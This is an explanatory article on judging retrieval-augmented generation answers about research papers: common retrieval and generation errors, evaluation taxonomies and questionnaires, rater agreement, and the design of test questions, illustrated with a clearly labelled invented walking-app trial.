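# Evaluating answers from retrieval-augmented generation over research documents: accuracy, completeness and human perception

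## The task and a worked example

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions from documents instead of from memory. A program called the retriever searches a collection for relevant passages, and the language model, called the generator, then writes an answer from them, usually with citations. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the term in 2020, and RAG has since become the default way to connect a model to text outside its training data. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that without RAG, a model invents answers about things it never saw, and even its right answers come with no passage to support them.

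Researchers use RAG to ask questions about their own group's papers, a set of project reports, or the published literature. The answers read fluently whether or not they are right, and the reader has often not read the documents. Judging the answers is therefore a separate task, mainly for accuracy and completeness but also for less important qualities such as clarity.

### From question to answer

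Before any questions are asked, software splits each document into passages ("chunks") and turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a question arrives, the retriever computes its embedding and selects the passages with the closest embeddings. Many systems also search for passages that share words with the question. Another model, the reranker, then compares the question with each candidate passage directly and reorders the list. The top passages go into the generator's prompt along with the question.

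Two systems built for scientists differ greatly in scale. Boscoe, Saikrishnan and colleagues (2026) tested *AquiLLM*, which a research group can host itself, on 31 documents that five astronomers had put together. It cuts text into passages of 2,048 characters, each overlapping the next by 384 so that a sentence split at a boundary still appears whole in one of them, and it accepts only citations to passages that the retriever returned. Asai, He and colleagues (2024) built *OpenScholar* to cover the whole literature. It searches 45 million open-access papers, split into about 234 million passages of 250 words. Its reranker keeps at most three passages from any one paper. The generator writes a draft, then up to three comments on it (for instance, that it covers results from only one type of task), searches again where a comment calls for more material, and revises. A last step looks for claims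 that need a citation and lack one.

OpenScholar's 2024 models are outdated, but its design has lasted. Ai2, the research institute behind it, announced in *Now in Nature* (2026) that *Nature* had accepted the paper, and traced two of the institute's current report-writing systems back to OpenScholar.

Tang and colleagues distinguish pipelines from agents by who decides the steps. In a pipeline the designer sets their order in advance, while in an agent the model chooses at run time whether to search, what to search for, and how often. The "deep research" products of OpenAI and Google are agents, and *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes their common loop as planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesising. For anyone judging the answers, the main consequence is that two runs on the same question may rely on different passages. Astronomers who used AquiLLM found that repeating a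 question sometimes produced a conflicting answer, and sometimes an answer with no visible search behind it.

### Where answers go wrong

The most basic failure is that the right passage never reaches the generator. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) separates two ways this can happen. The retriever may find nothing from the right document, or it may find the passage but a later step drops it before the prompt is complete. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, give an example in which the problem begins earlier, when the document is split into passages. Their retriever missed the passage explaining why the Philippines is prone to typhoons because that passage referred to it only as "the country". Research papers often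 use such phrases ("the intervention group", "our method"), so the same problem probably occurs with them.

Even with the right passage in the prompt, the generator can misread it. One answer in Leung and colleagues' study overstated a company's cut in liabilities by adding two numbers that should not have been combined. The generator can also invent details. In Boscoe and colleagues' study, astronomers asked how a particular measure of a galaxy's brightness is computed. The system first replied that it could not find the method, then gave an explanation that the documents did not support. Misreading and invention can be hard to tell apart. The same system put the gap in bias between two models at 2.4 times, when the source supported 1.2. The researchers classified this error as an invented detail, but a misreading would have looked the same.

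A related fault is answering a question that the documents don't cover. Leung and colleagues asked how much a company had raised in December 2018, which the documents did not state, and the system replied that the company had raised nothing. The same mistake in a research setting would be reporting that a trial found no effect when nobody had tested for one.

An answer can also leave out facts. Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024), in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*, found that some answers omitted information that was in the prompt. A request for the key points of documents A, B and C can easily lead to this. Facts can also be missing because the retriever didn't find them. *RPC-Bench* (2026), which tests the understanding of research papers, gives an example of each problem. One answer was incomplete or wrong because the search missed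 the paper's main innovations, and another because the generator made poor use of what the search had found. A reader who sees only the answer cannot tell which happened. An answer with all the right facts may still be hard to use, for instance because it ignores a request for a table or is too general for the person asking.

Poor searching causes a good part of what looks like poor writing. The best count here comes from Leung and colleagues, who examined 377 wrong answers by hand and traced 161 to retrieval, 77 to the splitting of documents, 46 to reranking and 93 to the generator. They blamed the earliest stage that showed a fault, which tilts the count against the early stages, and their documents were company reports, court judgments and hospital records, not research papers. Still, when they split the text at sentence boundaries and passed more passages along, wrong answers to the 3,108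 English questions fell from 832 to 534 by an automatic count.

### One paper, several papers, a whole literature

How much can go wrong in an answer depends heavily on how many documents it needs. *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (Mayfield, McNamee and colleagues, 2024) contrasts simple needs, which a short answer pointing to a single source can meet, with complex ones, which require many facts from potentially many sources.

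Questions about a single paper are the easiest to write and check. *ScholarStack* (2026) uses two public collections of such questions, Qasper and PeerQA. Some single-paper questions require more than a simple lookup. *ResearchQA* (2026) includes questions whose evidence is split between two or more distant sections of the same paper, so no single passage is enough to answer them.

To answer a question about several papers, the system has to find each one and then compare their findings. The astronomers rated AquiLLM's answers from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, meaning how well they stuck to the documents. Factual lookups averaged 4.17 and comparisons 2.97, a large gap on a five-point scale. One participant said that "when asked to reason across papers it fell apart". The study was small (four lookup questions, three comparison questions, five raters from one group), and the generator was a 2026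 community variant of the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B, so a stronger model might well narrow the gap.

*Automatic Inter-document Multi-hop Scientific QA Generation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate searching from reasoning. Each question needs two biomedical papers, and the system receives one and must find the other. The best retriever, voyage-3-large, ranked the right paper first 67% of the time among 30 candidates and 24% of the time among 8,211. The second figure is probably too low, because the researchers made sure that only one paper fitted each question among the 30 candidates, but not in the larger collection, where some of the "wrong" papers may also have fitted. GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 0.900 out of 1 when given the right paper and 0.775 when given the paper the retriever ranked first among the 30. Two human experts given the right paper scored 0.975. GPT-5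 also graded the answers, so its exact score is less reliable, but every other model tested also did worse with the retrieved paper.

OpenScholar is built for questions about a whole literature, where nobody can list in advance every paper that a good answer should draw on. Experts needed about an hour to write each model answer for its test. Tests with fewer papers are no real substitute. *SciDocBench* (2026) uses questions that span two to four papers and acknowledges that real literature reviews may span dozens.

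### Three comparisons

Judging an answer mostly means holding it up against some other text. Yu, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, sort the measures by which text that is:

- Answer against question gives relevance: does the answer address what the person asked?
- Answer against source passages gives faithfulness: do the claims follow from what the retriever supplied?
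- Answer against a reference answer, one already known to be good, gives correctness.

An answer can follow its passages and still be wrong, because the paper is wrong or out of date. It can also be true without any support in the passages, if the generator drew the fact from its training data. For this reason, the two annotators in *ragR* (2026) judged support using only the supplied passages, not their own knowledge, and rated relevance separately.

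*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) shows the risk of relying on one comparison. Answers scored between 0.893 and 0.902 for faithfulness with retrieval, but 0.978 without any passages. This is because the scoring tool counted a claim as faithful unless it contradicted the passages, and without passages there was nothing to contradict.

Most other qualities are variants of these comparisons. Completeness reverses the comparison with the reference, measuring how much of what a good answer needs appears in this one. Citation support is faithfulness to the specific passage that a sentence cites. Form is the exception, because a judge can assess it without a second text. For example, one of Mayfield and colleagues' four questions about a report is whether the information fits together usefully.

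The judge may be a person or an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to score or compare answers. Either can give pointwise ratings, scoring one answer at a time on a scale, as the astronomers did, or pairwise ratings, choosing the better of two answers.

Whoever judges the answers, it matters whether a second judge would reach the same verdict. Raw agreement can mislead, because two raters who each approve nine claims in ten at random will agree on 82% of them. Some measures correct for chance agreement, so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Four graduate students checked 210 of Lee and colleagues' question-and-answer pairs and rated 202 perfect, so the researchers reported such a measure, Gwet's AC1, which was 0.94. Correlation instead measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. A judge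 who always scores exactly one point higher than another judge correlates perfectly with them, even though the two never give the same score.

### The worked example

The following example is invented, including the trial, and no system wrote the answers. The retriever has supplied two passages from a paper on an app that guides people through a walking programme.

> Passage p1: "We randomly assigned 120 adults to an app-guided walking programme or to usual care. After 12 weeks, systolic blood pressure had fallen by 6 mmHg with the app and by 2 mmHg with usual care. App users walked 1,900 more steps a day."  
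> Passage p2: "Sixteen people left the app group and six left usual care. We did not follow anyone beyond 12 weeks."

Systolic pressure is the higher of the two numbers in a blood pressure reading and is measured in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). The question is whether the app lowered blood pressure and how far the result can be trusted.

Answer A has five sentences:

1. Systolic pressure fell 6 mmHg with the app and 2 mmHg with usual care [p1].
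2. The trial randomised 120 adults [p1].
3. The benefit lasted a year [p2].
4. Pressure therefore fell more with the app than without it [p1].
5. Some participants dropped out.

Answer B consists of one:

1. Systolic pressure fell 6 mmHg with the app and 2 mmHg with usual care [p1].

The question has two parts. Passage p1 contains the result, and p2 contains most of the reasons for caution.

The first sentence of Answer A matches p1 and directly addresses the first half of the question. The second is also accurate and has some bearing on trust, since random assignment is a good reason to credit the app with the difference, but the answer doesn't explain this. The third sentence, which claims that the benefit lasted a year, is the serious fault. Its citation makes it look checked, but according to p2 the researchers stopped at 12 weeks. The benefit may have lasted a year, but this trial cannot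 show that. Because the person asked how far to trust the result, this error does more harm than a mistake in the number of steps would have done.

Sentence 4 restates sentence 1 and adds nothing to the "6 and 2" already given. Sentence 5 is true and p2 supports it, but the answer doesn't cite p2 for it. The sentence is also too vague to be of much use, because it leaves out the important fact that 16 people left one group and 6 left the other. If most of those who stopped using the app were people it wasn't helping, the fall of 6 mmHg may overstate the app's benefit. The answer also doesn't mention the extra 1,900 steps a day, but this matters little because nobody asked about them.

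Answer B is entirely accurate, cites the right passage and takes a few seconds to read. But it answers only the first half of the question. It doesn't mention the people who left or the 12-week limit, so someone deciding whether to recommend the app would have to go back to the paper for both. Sensible readers could disagree about which answer they would rather have, because A tells them a little more than B but leaves them believing that the benefit lasts a year.

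## Which qualities to judge

Readers who disagree about Answers A and B may agree on every fact about them but care about different qualities. Evaluators therefore need to decide which qualities count, and what each one means, before they score an answer. *Evaluating Generative Ad Hoc Information Retrieval* (Gienapp, Scells and colleagues, 2024) lists ten qualities drawn from earlier research on search engines, question answering and summarisation. The paper was first posted in 2023, and other researchers have since built questionnaires on its list.

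### Ten dimensions in five groups

In an ordinary search, a person chooses sources, reads them and puts together an answer. A RAG system does all of this itself, so Gienapp and colleagues use ten dimensions to judge whether it found good sources, stuck to them and presented the result well. Some dimensions apply to a single statement and others only to the whole answer.

| Group | Dimension | Question for the judge | Applies to |
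|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Logical | Is the answer well structured and free of contradictions? | Whole answer |
| Coherence | Stylistic | Is the style of writing uniform? | Whole answer |
| Coverage | Broad | Does the answer cover diverse information? | Whole answer |
| Coverage | Deep | Is the information detailed and informative? | Whole answer |
| Consistency | External | Does the statement convey its source accurately? | Statement |
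| Consistency | Internal | Do the statements agree, with any conflict between views explained? | Whole answer |
| Correctness | Factual | Is the statement true, or at least verifiable? | Statement |
| Correctness | Topical | Is the statement within the scope of what the person needs? | Statement |
| Clarity | Language | Is the wording concise, correct, understandable and in a suitable register? | Statement |
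| Clarity | Content | Does the statement make clear what matters most and where it comes from? | Statement |

A statement can be anything from a phrase to a paragraph, provided that a judge can assess it with little or no surrounding text. Each sentence in Answer A can serve as a statement. A judge can mark the third as failing on external consistency because it claims a year-long benefit. Coverage is judged on the whole answer, because the failure to mention the 12-week limit can't be traced to any one sentence.

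The fourth sentence of Answer A is harder to judge. Its only fault is that it repeats the first sentence, so it does well on nearly every statement-level test. Gienapp and colleagues ask for concise wording, but they place it under language clarity, a statement-level dimension, so a judge who rates each sentence separately will miss the repetition.

Raters can still assess qualities of a whole answer by examining its parts. To estimate breadth, for instance, they can mark the topics in each statement and then look at the range across the answer.

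The order of statements in an answer also matters. Gienapp and colleagues assume that people read from the top, pay less attention as they go on, and stop when they have what they need. An early statement should therefore count for more than a late one, and the most important information should come first, as in a news article. These assumptions come from research on how people read documents, because nobody had yet studied how people read generated answers. The general advice seems sound, but how much less each successive sentence should count is an open question.

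### A questionnaire for answers about research papers

*Human-Centered Evaluation of RAG Outputs* (Mangold and Hoffmann, 2025) turned this list of dimensions into a questionnaire that raters can fill in. *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues, 2025) had applied the taxonomy to real RAG answers earlier that year, although Mangold and Hoffmann believed that nobody had. In that earlier study, crowd workers compared pairs of answers on six of the ten dimensions, using plain questions such as which response "is easier to follow?" for logical coherence. Whether crowd workers can tell six such qualities apart is a separate question. The four omitted dimensions cover much of what matters most for research papers. Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues left out external consistency and factual correctness because these require a close comparison with the sources,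 and both kinds of clarity because these depend on a reader's needs, which the test questions did not describe.

Mangold and Hoffmann worked with research papers from the start. Five researchers had given a RAG system requests such as "Summarize the paper", each about one or two papers. This produced 38 question-answer pairs. The first draft of the questionnaire had one item for each of the ten dimensions, with a five-point scale and written descriptions of scores 1, 3 and 5.

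Rating the 38 answers exposed several faults. The descriptions on a single scale did not always refer to the same thing, so it was unclear what a number meant. Logical coherence and internal consistency were hard to tell apart. Some answers made the same point several times, and no item captured this. After a revision, a second round on some of the same answers showed that the questionnaire also lacked items for how prominently an answer places its key information and for whether an explanation accompanies it. Mangold and Hoffmann made their last changes after a small trial, and ended with these twelve items:

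| Item | 5 | 3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence: logical | Clear line of reasoning, no contradictions | Partly structured, with confusing or conflicting statements | No clear line of reasoning, or confusing and conflicting statements |
| Coherence: stylistic | Consistent formatting | Some consistency | No consistency |
| Coverage: broad | All relevant aspects present | Some present | None present |
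| Coverage: deep | Depth suits the question | A little too deep or too shallow | Too deep or too shallow |
| Consistency: external | Word for word, or an entirely correct summary | Different words, same meaning | Different meaning, or invented content |
| Consistency: language | Same tone and usage throughout | Partly consistent | Inconsistent |
| Correctness: verifiability | Easy to check in the source | Some information checkable, some not | Not checkable in the source |
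| Correctness: user intent | Fits the subject of the question | Fits in part | Does not fit |
| Correctness: language | No errors in vocabulary or grammar | Partly correct | Incorrect |
| Clarity: language | Clear and in a suitable style | Partly unclear, or style partly unsuitable | Unclear or unsuitable |
| Clarity: saliency | Key information stands out | Stands out in part | Does not stand out |
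| Cyclicality: content | No repetition of wording or content | One repetition | Many repetitions |

Some of these scales need rewording before anyone reuses them. On the external consistency scale, an entirely correct summary earns a 5, while different words with the same meaning earn a 3. Nearly every good RAG answer is a paraphrase, so two careful raters could give the same accurate sentence different scores. On the depth scale, a 1 can mean either far too much detail or far too little, so someone trying to improve the system can't tell from the score which problem to fix.

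Giving the whole answer one mark per item also causes difficulty. Answer A has one invented claim and four sound sentences, and raters can't tell from the scale whether it should get a 1 for external consistency because it contains invented content, or a higher mark because most of it is accurate. Judging each statement separately would resolve this and also show which statement is wrong.

The new item on repetition is the clearest improvement, because reading an answer sentence by sentence misses repetition. Answer A, with its one repetition, would get a 3. The item on prominence ("saliency") separately scores half of what Gienapp and colleagues had put under content clarity. This fits their view that a reader may stop early. If Answer A had mentioned the 12-week limit only in its last sentence, it would have scored higher on coverage but still lost marks for prominence.

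Verifiability is easy to confuse with external consistency, and an invented claim will usually fail on both. The last sentence of Answer A fails only on verifiability, because it agrees with p2 but doesn't cite it, so the reader has to search for the evidence. This takes seconds with two passages, but in a 40-page report it could take so long that nobody checks the claim.

After the trial, Mangold and Hoffmann dropped "model clarity", their item for an accompanying explanation. One rater pointed out that a link to the source might count as an explanation, but that a real one would have to give causes, which seemed out of place here. The researchers also thought it impractical to supply an understandable explanation with every answer. Explainability therefore has no item of its own, but verifiability covers the part that most readers of research need, which is seeing where a claim came from.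 It doesn't cover why the system picked one paper over another.

### When the paper itself is wrong

Mangold and Hoffmann also removed factual correctness. They reasoned that external consistency already measures whether the answer agrees with its source, and that this may be enough for RAG whether or not the source is right. A rater had also found "objectively true" ambiguous, since it could refer to the document, common sense, the rater's own reasoning or a web search. The complaint is fair, because a rater with only one paper and a few hours can't establish whether a blood pressure trial reached the right result.

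But papers can be wrong. Suppose a journal retracted the walking trial because the blood pressure monitors were faulty. Answer B would still match p1 and cite it properly, so it would keep its high marks for external consistency and verifiability, and none of the other ten items would lower its score. It would still be a good answer for someone who asked what the paper reported, but it would be worthless to someone who asked whether the app lowers blood pressure, and the citation would make it more convincing.

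Mangold and Hoffmann recognise the risk and advise choosing source documents that are factually correct, but they treat the assessment of those documents as a separate matter. This is practical for a research group's own collection of a few dozen papers, because someone can check each paper once for retractions, corrections and later contrary results. It won't work for a system that searches millions of unvetted papers.

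The original taxonomy was stricter. Gienapp and colleagues accept that fact-checking is hard and that evaluators often settle for verifiability, but they require that a statement be attributable to a *reliable* reference, whereas the questionnaire requires only that the reader can find it in the source. Dropping factual correctness is therefore reasonable for testing whether the generator sticks to its passages, but a mistake when someone will act on the answer. In that case, the evaluator should also check the sources and judge the most important claims against the best available evidence. The answer's wording matters too, because a retraction may undermine the claim that "the app lowers blood pressure" even though it is still true that "the trial reported a fall of 6 mmHg".

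### What two raters and four answers can show

For the trial, Mangold and Hoffmann had GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025, answer four questions about a new research paper, including where and how the researchers had recruited participants. Two people rated the answers, and one of them also saw ratings and explanations from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Each person needed about two and a half hours.

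The raters' agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation (ICC), was 0.73, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.91. The ICC estimates the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things rated, rather than from the raters or chance. The version used here also falls if one rater is consistently more generous than the other. The confidence interval is compatible with anything from poor to excellent agreement.

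A bigger problem is what the figure measures. Mangold and Hoffmann describe the four answers as the things rated, but they report 11 and 11 degrees of freedom for the accompanying F-test. With two raters, both numbers should be one less than the number of things rated, so four answers would have given 3 and 3. The reported values imply that twelve things were rated, which must be the twelve questionnaire items, presumably with each rater's four scores for an item combined.

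On that reading, the ICC shows that the two raters broadly agreed on which qualities earned high or low marks across this small set, but not whether they agreed on which answers were better. Suppose one rater scores the four answers 4, 3, 2 and 1 for prominence of key information, and the other scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4. Their rankings are opposite, but both sets of scores average 2.5, so the raters would appear to agree perfectly on this item. Comparing answers or systems requires agreement about which answers are better, which this trial did not measure.

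The raters gave the questionnaire an average of 4.60 out of 5 for being understandable and useful. The lowest-rated item, at 3.5, was broad coverage, which was then defined as including diverse points of view. This made little sense for answers drawn from one paper, so the researchers redefined it as completeness. The rater who saw GPT-4o's scores had also marked "topical correctness" down when an answer contained false information, although the item was only about fitting the question, so the researchers renamed it "user intent".

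These changes came after the trial, so nobody has tested the final wording. Mangold and Hoffmann acknowledge that two raters are too few to establish validity. The questionnaire has better support from the earlier work on 38 answers about real papers, which found faults that the original taxonomy had missed.

### The same words with other meanings

In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans*, Popp, Keck and colleagues (2025) at Fraunhofer IIS, a German research institute, grouped eight criteria under two broad headings. Honesty covers correctness, context adherence, relevancy and completeness. Comprehensibility covers fluency, non-redundancy, understandability and readability. Unlike Mangold and Hoffmann, they separated correctness from context adherence, so in principle their raters could mark a claim as faithful to the context but false.

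Twenty raters judged eight short texts about why the institute runs listening tests. Four language models, the strongest of which was GPT-4, wrote the texts. In interviews afterwards, 45% of the raters reported difficulty deciding whether a text was honest. They thought honesty involved emotion and the author's intent, neither of which they could see in a paragraph about audio quality. Honesty is also a poor label because an answer that leaves out a fact is incomplete but not necessarily dishonest. The raters found that readability overlapped with fluency, and context adherence with relevance. Popp and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions were not standard.

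The definition of "answer relevancy" may have added to the confusion. Raters read that they should judge how relevant the *supplied context* was to the question, which describes the retriever's work rather than the answer.

*CCRS* (Muhamed, 2025) defines five measures for an LLM to judge instead of people: contextual coherence, question relevance, information density, answer correctness and information recall. Contextual coherence is mainly agreement with the retrieved passages, or faithfulness. Information density rewards a balance between brevity and substance, but no measure covers formatting or the placement of key information. Muhamed used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a 2024 model, to score six systems' answers to 4,719 biomedical questions, and did not compare the scores with human ratings.

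Muhamed found a correlation of 0.76 between correctness and recall, so the two measures overlapped considerably for these answers. Contextual coherence and correctness correlated at only 0.20, which is a further reason, though not a strong one, to doubt that agreement with the source can stand in for truth. The scoring method probably weakened this correlation, because Muhamed based most of the correctness score on an exact match with the reference answer, and an accurate paraphrase could score no more than 0.3.

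Even a single project can use a word in two ways. *Cog-RAG* (Hu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) used an LLM judge both to compare answers and to score them. In the comparisons, clarity meant giving complete information without verbosity or redundancy. In the scoring, it meant plain, unambiguous wording, with no mention of length. The test set *RARE* (2025) has a rubric for checking its own questions and answers, in which a missing fact lowers the correctness mark and redundancy can lower the clarity mark.

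| Word | Meanings in different schemes |
|---|---|
| Clarity | Concise, understandable wording that shows what matters and where it comes from (Gienapp and colleagues); no verbosity or redundancy, or else plain wording with no mention of length (Hu and colleagues); concise, unambiguous wording (*RARE*) |
| Coherence | Good structure and uniform style (Gienapp and colleagues); agreement with the retrieved passages (Muhamed) |
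| Consistency | Agreement with the sources, or between statements (Gienapp and colleagues); uniform tone, as one of two items (Mangold and Hoffmann); smooth flow and good connections between parts (Hu and colleagues) |
| Correctness | Agreement with a sample answer (Yu and colleagues); agreement with the source text, with nothing missing (*RARE*); verifiability, fit to the question and good grammar, as three items (Mangold and Hoffmann) |
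| Relevance | Fit between answer and question (Yu and colleagues); fit between supplied text and question (Popp and colleagues); fit to the question with nothing unnecessary (Hu and colleagues) |
| Completeness, coverage or recall | Share of the relevant information in the supplied text (Popp and colleagues); share of the essential information in a reference answer (Muhamed); diversity and depth of information (Gienapp and colleagues) |

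These differences change scores. If the retriever had returned only p1 and the answer reported everything relevant in it, the answer would be complete under Popp and colleagues' definition. Under Muhamed's, it would be missing the 16 people who left the app group, the six who left usual care and the 12-week limit, if the reference answer included them.

Surveys can also confuse these terms. *FeB4RAG* (Wang, 2024) compared RAG answers side by side, and Yu and colleagues list its four standards as consistency, correctness, clarity and coverage. They then equate "correctness" with the accuracy of retrieval, although in their own scheme it is a property of the answer. A score for "correctness" or "clarity" therefore means little unless its author defines the term and names the text, if any, that the judge compared with the answer.

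### Choosing by use

Rating every answer on twelve items takes too long for most purposes, since two raters spent two and a half hours each on four answers. The choice of qualities should start from what someone will do with the answer and which fault would do the most harm. It also helps to draft the list before looking at any answers. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked experts, lay users and language models to write criteria for tasks in nutrition and mathematics teaching, first from the prompt alone and then after reading a model's output. After reading it, all three groups based criteria on what the output happened to contain, which risks fitting the test to a flawed answer. Reading still helped, because experts added criteria in response to errors and lay users in response to gaps. It therefore makes sense to draft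 the list from the question, then revise it once after reading a few answers.

The criteria depend on who drafts them. The experts' criteria focused on facts and preventing misconceptions, the lay users' on usability and presentation, and the models' on procedural checks. For research documents, someone who knows the field should write the criteria for accuracy and completeness, and someone who will use the answers should help choose the rest.

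For a fact lookup, such as how many adults a study randomised, the judge needs to check whether the fact is right, whether the cited passage supports it, and whether the system reports that the figure is missing when the paper doesn't give it. The answer is complete if it gives the fact with its unit and any essential condition. Logical structure, breadth and depth barely apply to a one-sentence answer. Mangold and Hoffmann's trial used questions close to fact lookups, so it hardly tested those three items.

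The questionnaire is best suited to summaries of a single paper, since many of the original 38 answers came from requests for one. Faithfulness and completeness matter most, and a complete summary includes the paper's limitations. Prominence, repetition and suitable depth are also worth rating, because a summary that buries the main result has failed. The rater must have read the paper. Whether its findings are true is a separate question, but someone should at least check that it has not been retracted.

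A literature synthesis needs the longest list of qualities. Breadth here means coverage of the relevant papers, and usually only someone who knows the field will notice that an important one is missing. Papers will disagree, so the handling of conflicting findings needs its own item. Gienapp and colleagues' internal consistency is a better model for this than Mangold and Hoffmann's general item on contradictions. Judges also need to assess correctness again, as well as the quality of the sources, because an answer can report ten weak studies faithfully and still mislead. They should assess citation support statement by statement, since few readers will open every paper.

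Many real questions fall between these types. The question about the walking app, for example, concerns a single paper but asks both for a result and how far to trust it. Evaluators would only need to judge the answer's faithfulness, its citation support, whether it covers both parts of the question, and how prominently it states any warnings. They can leave out the items on tone and formatting.

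Once the list is short enough, two people should separately rate the same few answers and compare their marks for each answer as well as for each item. Any differences may come from an item's wording. If one rater lowers the mark for "relevance" because a claim is false, as happened in Mangold and Hoffmann's trial, the item needs a narrower name or a clearer description before anyone rates the remaining answers.

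## Choosing questions and documents for the test

A score measures only how a system did on particular questions about particular documents. If those questions are easier or tidier than the ones people will ask, careful rating can't correct for that. Good questions are harder to get than suitable documents. The documents should normally be the ones the system will use, since scanned project reports cause different failures from recent journal articles.

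### Where the questions come from

Real questions come from a system's logs or from the people who will use it. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compares 322 questions that students submitted for a university faculty's information system with 1,851 that a model wrote from the system's documents. The students' questions averaged 6.8 words and the model's 15.7. The students concentrated on a few topics but also asked about matters that the model never covered. Tuning on the generated questions favoured a slower retriever whose word-matching component helped with long questions but not with the students' short ones. But real questions are often vague and come without written answers, and a new system has no logs.

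Experts can write questions instead, but what they have read beforehand affects what they ask. *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers* (Dasigi, Lo and colleagues, 2021) presents Qasper, a set of 5,049 questions on 1,585 papers about language processing. The question writers saw only each paper's title and abstract, and other people found the answers. This puts the question writers in a position like that of someone deciding whether to read a paper, and it stops them from copying the paper's wording. It also produces generic questions. In a sample of 200, a third could have been asked about most papers in the field, such as "What datasets do they use?"

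*PeerQA* (Baumgärtner, Briscoe and Gurevych, 2025) took 579 questions from peer reviews of 208 papers and asked the papers' authors to answer them. Reviewers have read the whole paper, so they ask harder questions, but they are looking for weaknesses. In a sample of 100 questions, 44% sought clarification of methods or data, and 12% asked the authors to justify a decision. The authors' answers are expert but sometimes contain facts that are not in the paper, so *PeerQA* also compared each system's answer with the passages that the authors had marked as evidence.

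*RPC-Bench* (January 2026) is the large successor to PeerQA, with about 61,300 questions on 4,150 computer science papers. Its answers come from the authors' replies to reviewers. People checked only the validation and test questions, about a quarter of the total. *SciDQA* (2024) also uses peer reviews, and about 11% of its questions require a second paper that the question mentions. For other fields, *SciDocBench* has questions written by experts on 116 papers in five fields.

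Questions written by a model are cheap and cover a collection evenly. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote all 6,211 questions in *ResearchQA*, on 494 papers in eight fields. But a model that starts from a passage tends to reuse the passage's wording, which makes the passage easier to retrieve. In *ResearchQA*, a Gemini model also graded the answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the eight models tested, scored a perfect 5 for factual accuracy. *Can LLMs Be Trusted for Evaluating RAG Systems?* (2025) lists as unresolved whether a test remains reliable when one model writes, answers and grades the questions. All eight models scored at least 4.7, so favouritism may not have mattered much, but scores this close are also weak evidence of which model is better.

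A sensible compromise is to have a model draft the questions and an expert check them. Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) did this in *MARO* for a RAG system that answers questions from 245 Korean policy reports. Claude Fable 5.1 drafted 100 questions with answers and evidence, and an information systems professor checked every one. A specialist in each policy area might have caught more. Even a few dozen real questions are worth collecting first, because they show how long, vague and specialised the drafted ones should be.

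### Kinds of question

Five kinds cover most of what people ask of research documents. The examples here concern the invented walking trial.

| Kind | Example | What the answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | How many adults took part? | One fact from p1 |
| Method | How did people end up in each group? | Random assignment, from p1 |
| Comparison | Did pressure fall more with the app than without it? | Both results from p1 |
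| Limitation | How far can the result be trusted? | The dropouts and the 12-week limit, from p2 |
| Synthesis | Do walking apps lower blood pressure? | This trial and others, including any that disagree |

Published sets cover these kinds unevenly. A quarter of the questions in *RPC-Bench* ask whether a claim is true or false, 14% ask why an experiment came out as it did, and 12% compare methods. None of its nine categories is specifically for limitations, and like Qasper and PeerQA it deals with one paper at a time. Evaluators who use one of these sets will have to write the limitation and synthesis questions themselves. The mix also affects the average score, since adding lookup questions raises the average of a system that is good at lookups. Evaluators should therefore match the mix to the expected use and report results for each kind separately.

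### Marking the evidence

Each question should come with a reference answer and a record of where the evidence is, so that an evaluator can tell whether the retriever or the generator caused a wrong answer. Dasigi and colleagues asked annotators to mark the smallest set of paragraphs, tables and figures that answered the question, and to use a table or figure only when the text lacked the information. Of the answers that relied on text alone, 55.5% needed more than one paragraph. About 12% of answers needed a table or figure.

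Marking only the smallest set of passages keeps the labels simple, but it penalises a retriever that finds the same fact elsewhere in the paper. *ResearchQA* addresses this by listing alternative passages for each required section and requiring a system to cite at least one from every section. For the question about the walking app, an evaluator would require one passage with the result and one with the reasons for caution, and would accept the abstract in place of p1 if it gave the same figures.

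Even careful labelling misses evidence. Khoeurn and colleagues checked 195 claims from 20 of their system's answers. The marked passages supported 24% of the claims, and other passages that the retriever had returned supported 55%. They chose answers that were more complete than a simpler system's, so the gap may be smaller for other answers, but a retriever's score against marked evidence is probably too low. Recording the page and the quoted text is also safer than recording a chunk number, which changes whenever someone splits the documents differently.

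Questions about figures need an extra check, because the answer may also appear in the text. Jonah, Akinseloyin and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG*, found that when a model wrote figure questions from captions, 25 of 34 answers appeared in the caption. Systems that saw only text answered 14% to 20% of these questions correctly. They answered none of the questions written from the image, after the researchers had confirmed that the caption didn't contain the answers. Searching the caption and surrounding text for each answer takes little time and shows whether a question tests figure reading.

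Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way for Assessing Document Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, found four faults in earlier tests:

- Many tested only the retriever or only the generator, which hides how errors in one affect the other.
- Many questions assumed that the system already had the right document. "What was the sample size?" is a fair question about one paper but meaningless across 3,000.
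- Test builders wrote a question from one page and counted only that page as evidence, although others also contained the answer.
- Some multi-step questions merely joined two unrelated lookups, so they required no reasoning from one step to the next.

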